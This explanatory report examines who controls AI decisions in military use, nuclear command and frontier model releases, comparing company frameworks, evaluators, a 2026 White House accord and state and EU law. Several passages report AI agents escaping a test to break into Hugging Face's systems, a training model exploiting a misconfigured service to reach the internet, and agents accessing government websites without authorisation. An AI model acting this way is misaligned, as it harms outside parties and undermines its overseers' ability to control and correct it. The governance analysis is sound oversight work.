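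Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum is cautious. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, emphasises its testing requirements and its ban on unlawful surveillance with AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads it as putting rapid adoption ahead of governance, and the privacy group EPIC thinks it removes guardrails. These readings are compatible if we consider who checks the systems. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum makes the military chain of command accountable for how it uses AI and leaves out external regulators. The armed forces may therefore test their systems thoroughly, but the officers who judge the results answer to the same leaders who want the systems quickly.

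The memorandum also weakens a check that suppliers had tried to impose, by telling agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their technology. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic had insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude model to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. As Klare reports, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI, and he declared the company a "supply chain risk". The dispute went to court. Hegseth has a point, since nobody elected Anthropic to decide how the country fights. But his argument is stronger if some public body outside the Pentagon, such as a committee of Congress, can enforce its own limits.

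### Human control of nuclear weapons

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States said it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to use them. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American promise covers the information that reaches the president, while the agreement with China mentions only the decision. Under the narrower promise, an AI system could analyze satellite data, detect an apparent attack and rank the possible responses, and a president who picked the first one would still count as having kept human control. A judge with a risk score is in a similar position, but she has more time and a higher court can review her decision.

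A nuclear missile launched from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast could arrive in half that time or less. Once officers have confirmed the warning and reached the president, he may have only a few minutes to decide.

A promise of human control also does not specify which humans have to agree. The two-person rule for American missile crews does not bind the president, who can order a launch without anyone's consent. In the terms used for bail judges, this is close to personal rule. Supporters of this arrangement say that requiring a second signature could stop the country from responding in time, which might tempt an enemy to strike first. Critics reply that a second signature could at least be required when the president wants to use nuclear weapons first, because no incoming missile would then set a deadline.

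Governments can also give themselves more time to decide. A country with submarines that would survive a first strike doesn't have to launch before the enemy's missiles land, so its leader can wait to find out whether the warning was real. The extra time probably improves the decision more than any rule about who makes it.

### When no rule fits

Those who favour wide discretion in a crisis have a good argument. Officials write rules for situations they can imagine, and designers fit algorithms to cases that have already happened. Neither rules nor algorithms cover an unprecedented emergency, so following the rule may be disastrous, and somebody has to decide from the facts at hand. The delegation model supports this argument. If novelty doubles the range of possible right answers (*w* = 2), a fixed rule loses 0.333, while a decision-maker who leans by 0.2 loses only 0.040. Capping her choices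 reduces her loss only slightly, to 0.035.

But an emergency may also increase the lean. A leader who gains power from a crisis has reasons to exaggerate and prolong it. If *b* rises to 0.6, full discretion loses 0.360, more than even the ill-fitting rule, while capped discretion loses 0.216. The case for unlimited discretion in an emergency therefore holds only if the leader's aims stay close to the public's when the temptation to depart from them is greatest.

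A legislature can limit emergency powers without foreseeing the emergency or prescribing how a leader should handle it. It can decide in advance who may declare an emergency, how long the powers last, who can end them, and which acts remain forbidden. The Roman republic let a consul name a dictator for a particular task, normally for no more than six months. South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and any extension after the first needs the support of 60 per cent of its members. South Korea's constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority in parliament demands it, which is why parliament's vote to lift it in December 2024 had legal force.

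Whether such limits work depends on their details. In the United States, a national emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, so the person who holds the powers decides whether to keep them. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end the emergency he had declared to fund a border wall. South Africa's design is stronger because the powers lapse unless the assembly renews them, and each renewal after the first needs broad support. Even good limits can fail against a leader with an army, as they did when Julius Caesar took the dictatorship for ten years and then for life.

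Expiry dates and votes also work only when an emergency lasts long enough for people to use them. They suit an epidemic or a wave of cyberattacks, where the first decisions have to be quick but a legislature can review them within days. They cannot check a launch order that takes effect in minutes. When a decision is both that fast and irreversible, only limits already in place when the alarm sounds can work, such as a requirement for a second person's consent, a list of forbidden options, or forces that can survive an attack long enough to let a leader wait.

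## Who decides whether the most capable AI systems are trained and released

Nobody can recall a powerful AI model once its developer has published it for anyone to copy. Even a model that runs only on its developer's computers can do harm before anyone stops it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yet no American law requires a *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, to get anyone's permission before it trains or releases one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have instead published their own procedures for these decisions.

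### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model that reaches the framework's "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the company must also reduce the risks during development.

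Someone still has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), written to meet the company's duties under Californian and European law, describes this as a "holistic judgment" based on test results, the quality of those tests and other evidence. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out, which is a cautious use of judgement. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. That wording would allow a leader in a hurry to skip both steps.

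Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy gave the final decision on safeguards to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Changes to the policy required the board's approval, and the board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust first.

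The Trust is a small body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors. In April 2026, Anthropic expanded the Trust's role with version 3.2 of the policy, which lets the trustees request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports on the dangers of its models and approve the choice of reviewers. The company must also brief the trustees regularly.

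Google DeepMind spreads the decision across committees. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum that approves model releases and a separate council of Google's senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. An internal council chaired by two executives evaluates research and projects, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. The company updated its capability levels in April 2026, in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Before a general release, a corporate governance body must approve a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, according to a summary in ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Frontier Risk welcomed the update but called its governance section thin and criticized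 the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who assess capabilities and safeguards | Internal review councils |
| Who decides | The company's leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2024 version) | Launch Review forum |
| Who can demand reasons | Safety and Security Committee | The board and the Trust | Google's managers and Alphabet's board |
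| Who can reverse the decision | The committee, for releases | The board, whose majority the Trust can elect | Google's managers and Alphabet's board |

Suppose each company replaced its chief executive with someone who cared more about speed. OpenAI's new chief executive could start rejecting recommendations that his predecessor would have accepted, without violating the company's framework. Anthropic's would share the decision with an officer who works for him. Less might change at Google DeepMind, where a forum approves releases, but Google can replace the forum's members.

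At each company, someone can demand reasons for these decisions but may not have the final say. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control about half of the shareholder votes. A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' agreement. In an online discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, one commenter argued that Anthropic's board could lawfully dismiss the chief executive for the public's benefit, even at great cost to shareholders, but doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice. OpenAI's board used a similar power in 2023 to dismiss its chief executive.

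### Five days in November 2023

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time. Its directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive without anyone's permission. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Many employees also stood to lose money, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at around 86 billion dollars. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him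 left the board.

The staff and Microsoft, rather than a court or regulator, reversed the decision by threatening to leave the directors in charge of an almost empty company. Staff who refuse to cooperate usually restrain a leader, but here they protected him from the board that was supposed to check him.

It is less clear that any board would have failed. The directors wanted Altman to explain his actions but barely explained their own, so employees had little to weigh against their loyalty and their shares. Directors who had prepared a detailed explanation and talked to Microsoft beforehand might have succeeded.

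The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated Altman's dismissal for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety or the pace of development. The episode therefore also didn't test whether a board can stop a dangerous model. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, later said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. If she is right, for a long time the board had the power to remove him but lacked the information it needed to use that power well.

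OpenAI has since created a narrower power to hold back releases. In May 2024 it set up the Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member. Peters reported in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* that the committee became an independent board committee that September, chaired by Zico Kolter, with authority to delay launches over safety concerns. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Under terms agreed with the attorney general of Delaware, the committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would permit it.

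This power may be easier to sustain than the one that failed in 2023, because staff who would quit over losing their chief executive probably wouldn't quit over a model released a month late. But the power covers releases more clearly than training, and it is unclear from OpenAI's explanations of its delays in 2026 whether the committee has ever used it.

### What decided the pauses of 2026

Anthropic's original policy, GovAI explains, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced that policy in February 2026. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

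The leaders' judgement decided the outcome, because they changed the written rule itself and no outside body had to agree. The public record does not show whether the Trust objected.

Their main argument was that a careful company achieves little by stopping alone. Suppose each of the 12 companies with a safety framework independently has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster over some period. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72 per cent. If one company became perfectly safe, the chance would fall only to 69 per cent, but if a common rule halved every company's risk, it would fall to 46 per cent. This calculation, however, treats the 12 companies as equally dangerous. If most of the risk comes from the two or three most capable models, a pause by one of the leaders would matter much more.

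OpenAI's pause in August is the best evidence that a written rule can matter. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The Hugging Face breach was one reason for the changes OpenAI made that month. Another, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), was the company's finding that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for models that reach that threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached it.

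The rule still left OpenAI's leaders to decide what to stop and for how long, because its test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. They were also rewriting the framework at the time. Hugging Face, an outside company, played some part too, because it had disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The record doesn't show how much the rule, the leaders' judgment, and the disclosure each contributed.

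As far as the public record shows, OpenAI's leaders had no specific rule to follow when they paused training in September. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a badly configured network service and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's later account. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, instead links the pause to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it was still working on a framework to codify this.

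The company has since built a "control room" that can cut off a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. This addresses the problem of speed, but someone must still be authorized and willing to give the instruction.

Also on 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the model was better than earlier ones at persisting with a task when it ran into difficulties, but that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Beaumont attributes the delay to concerns the company's researchers had raised.

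This is the best example of leaders going beyond a written rule. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds cover dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, and a model can exceed a user's instructions without crossing any of them. But Jain's statement does not show who set the bar, whether the advisory group recommended the delay, or whether the committee would have insisted on it. The announcement also came the day before AI executives met President Trump, which may have affected its timing.

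Anthropic later paused even though it had dropped its pledge to do so. The company delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents. If so, its leaders chose a pause that their own policy may not have required. These decisions show that leaders sometimes pause without a rule requiring it. They don't show whether the same leaders would accept a much longer delay, or whether their successors would accept any delay.

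### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month OpenAI published principles for outside safety audits. According to the Russian report *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (iXBT, 2026), outsiders would review the company's safety cases, test its safeguards, check its risk evaluations and investigate serious incidents. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The table is based on the blogger thezvi's account in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

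| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
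| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of the terms protect the evaluators' independence. OpenAI may not demand that Apollo remove material from its reports simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so.

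Even so, this is much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, complained that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee who is not on an approved list can contact Apollo, but Apollo must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, which would discourage a nervous employee from reporting a problem. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge. They were reportedly dismissed for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration, which may make their former colleagues even more nervous.

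OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that evaluators may ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the access over time. thezvi agrees that the four are good choices and that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this. His more important objection is that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had also asked to study internal incidents, but its first assessment covers a single training run.

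OpenAI commissioned these audits, chose the evaluators and agreed the scope with them. The evaluators can question the company's researchers and publish criticism, but they cannot stop a training run or a release. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027, with information on how test results affect decisions to release models, which would give an outsider a much closer view of those decisions.

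### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. It commits each company to four layers of checks, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes:

1. Controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking into other systems.
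2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from both and makes sure the company acts on them.

The Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe one method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Its signatories acknowledged that the measures might later become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Trump then announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. But as of early October, nothing he had published gave it a role in enforcing the Accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*

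On 3 December task force officials met the companies and set dates. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same January date. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has already counted its agreements with the four evaluators towards its commitments under the Accord.

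The dates make the Accord easier to check, since by February anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. The Accord still leaves all the decisions with the companies. The board committee is the only layer with authority over the chief executive, and how much power it has depends on who controls the board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who displease him.

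### What the law can demand

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a violation. This gives a company's promises some legal force, but the company may change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. At OpenAI, the legal department runs that process. Under the company's Frontier Governance Framework, important changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which may not mean that they have to approve the changes.

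The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro reports that he described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on these allegations, but a lawsuit can force a company to answer questions that it could refuse to answer if an evaluator it had hired asked them.

Illinois's SB 315 would require frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, while California's new laws on auditors let companies choose whether to be audited. A company can train and release several models between audits, so a yearly audit would mainly show whether the company had followed its procedures.

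The European Commission has the clearest power of any body outside the companies to reverse a release. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, whoever the developer's chief executive is. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

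The Commission can take a model off the European market but not the American one, and it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. It also has much less power over a model that a developer is still training or uses only internally. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, before the developer had released the models involved.

### Whether the companies should keep the final judgement

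Developers argue, with some good evidence, that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology. Nobody writing thresholds for hacking and weapons had planned for a model that was too persistent to release. Measurement is also unsettled. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes, according to InfoCom, that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. If a legislature fixed such a limit today, developers might soon exceed the intended level of ability without breaking the law.

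Rules that become outdated should be revised often, and someone other than the company they restrain can revise them. OpenAI partly agrees. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to establish safeguards now and strengthen them as they learn. Unsettled science also weakens the case for relying on company leaders' judgement, because if nobody can reliably measure whether a model is safe, executives are guessing too. As in the delegation model, giving them wide discretion makes sense only if their aims stay close to the public's.

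OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for monitoring catastrophic risks in August, while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports. A few months earlier, the company had named its Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to its governance framework. Other groups took over the team's work, so this may have been an ordinary reorganisation, but people with other responsibilities may find it harder to insist on a delay.

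OpenAI can answer that it has paused training and held back a model despite commercial pressure, and it says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. That counts against the claim that leaders always choose speed. It is weaker evidence about how they weigh speed against caution, because outsiders cannot see the proposed delays that were rejected.

Critics also point out that companies can rewrite their commitments when keeping them becomes expensive. Suppose a company has promised to wait for better safeguards. If it considers only the harm to itself, it will keep the promise as long as waiting would harm it less than the trust it would lose by publicly changing the policy. Waiting becomes more harmful to the company as models become more profitable and rivals get closer, so it may break the promise just when the danger the promise was meant for arrives.

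The companies' best reply is that they have also tightened their policies by rewriting them. Anthropic gave the Trust more power two months after dropping its pledge, and OpenAI added safeguards after the Hugging Face breach. If nobody could amend Anthropic's policy, it would still reflect whatever the company believed in 2023.

One way to keep this flexibility is to let a company's leaders tighten its rules on their own authority but require an outside body's consent to loosen them. Under this arrangement, OpenAI could still have held back GPT-6.1 Astra, while Anthropic would have needed consent, perhaps from the Trust, to drop its pledge. However, companies may write weak rules from the start if they know loosening them will be hard, and a rival that never made a pledge would not need anyone's consent.

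A common rule for all developers would solve that problem, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic now support some form of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation on the pace of frontier development on the same day that Altman and Brockman proposed their limits. InfoCom notes that OpenAI's text describes how far AI may exceed human abilities as a decision for society, but does not explain how to enforce the limits or what role governments would play.
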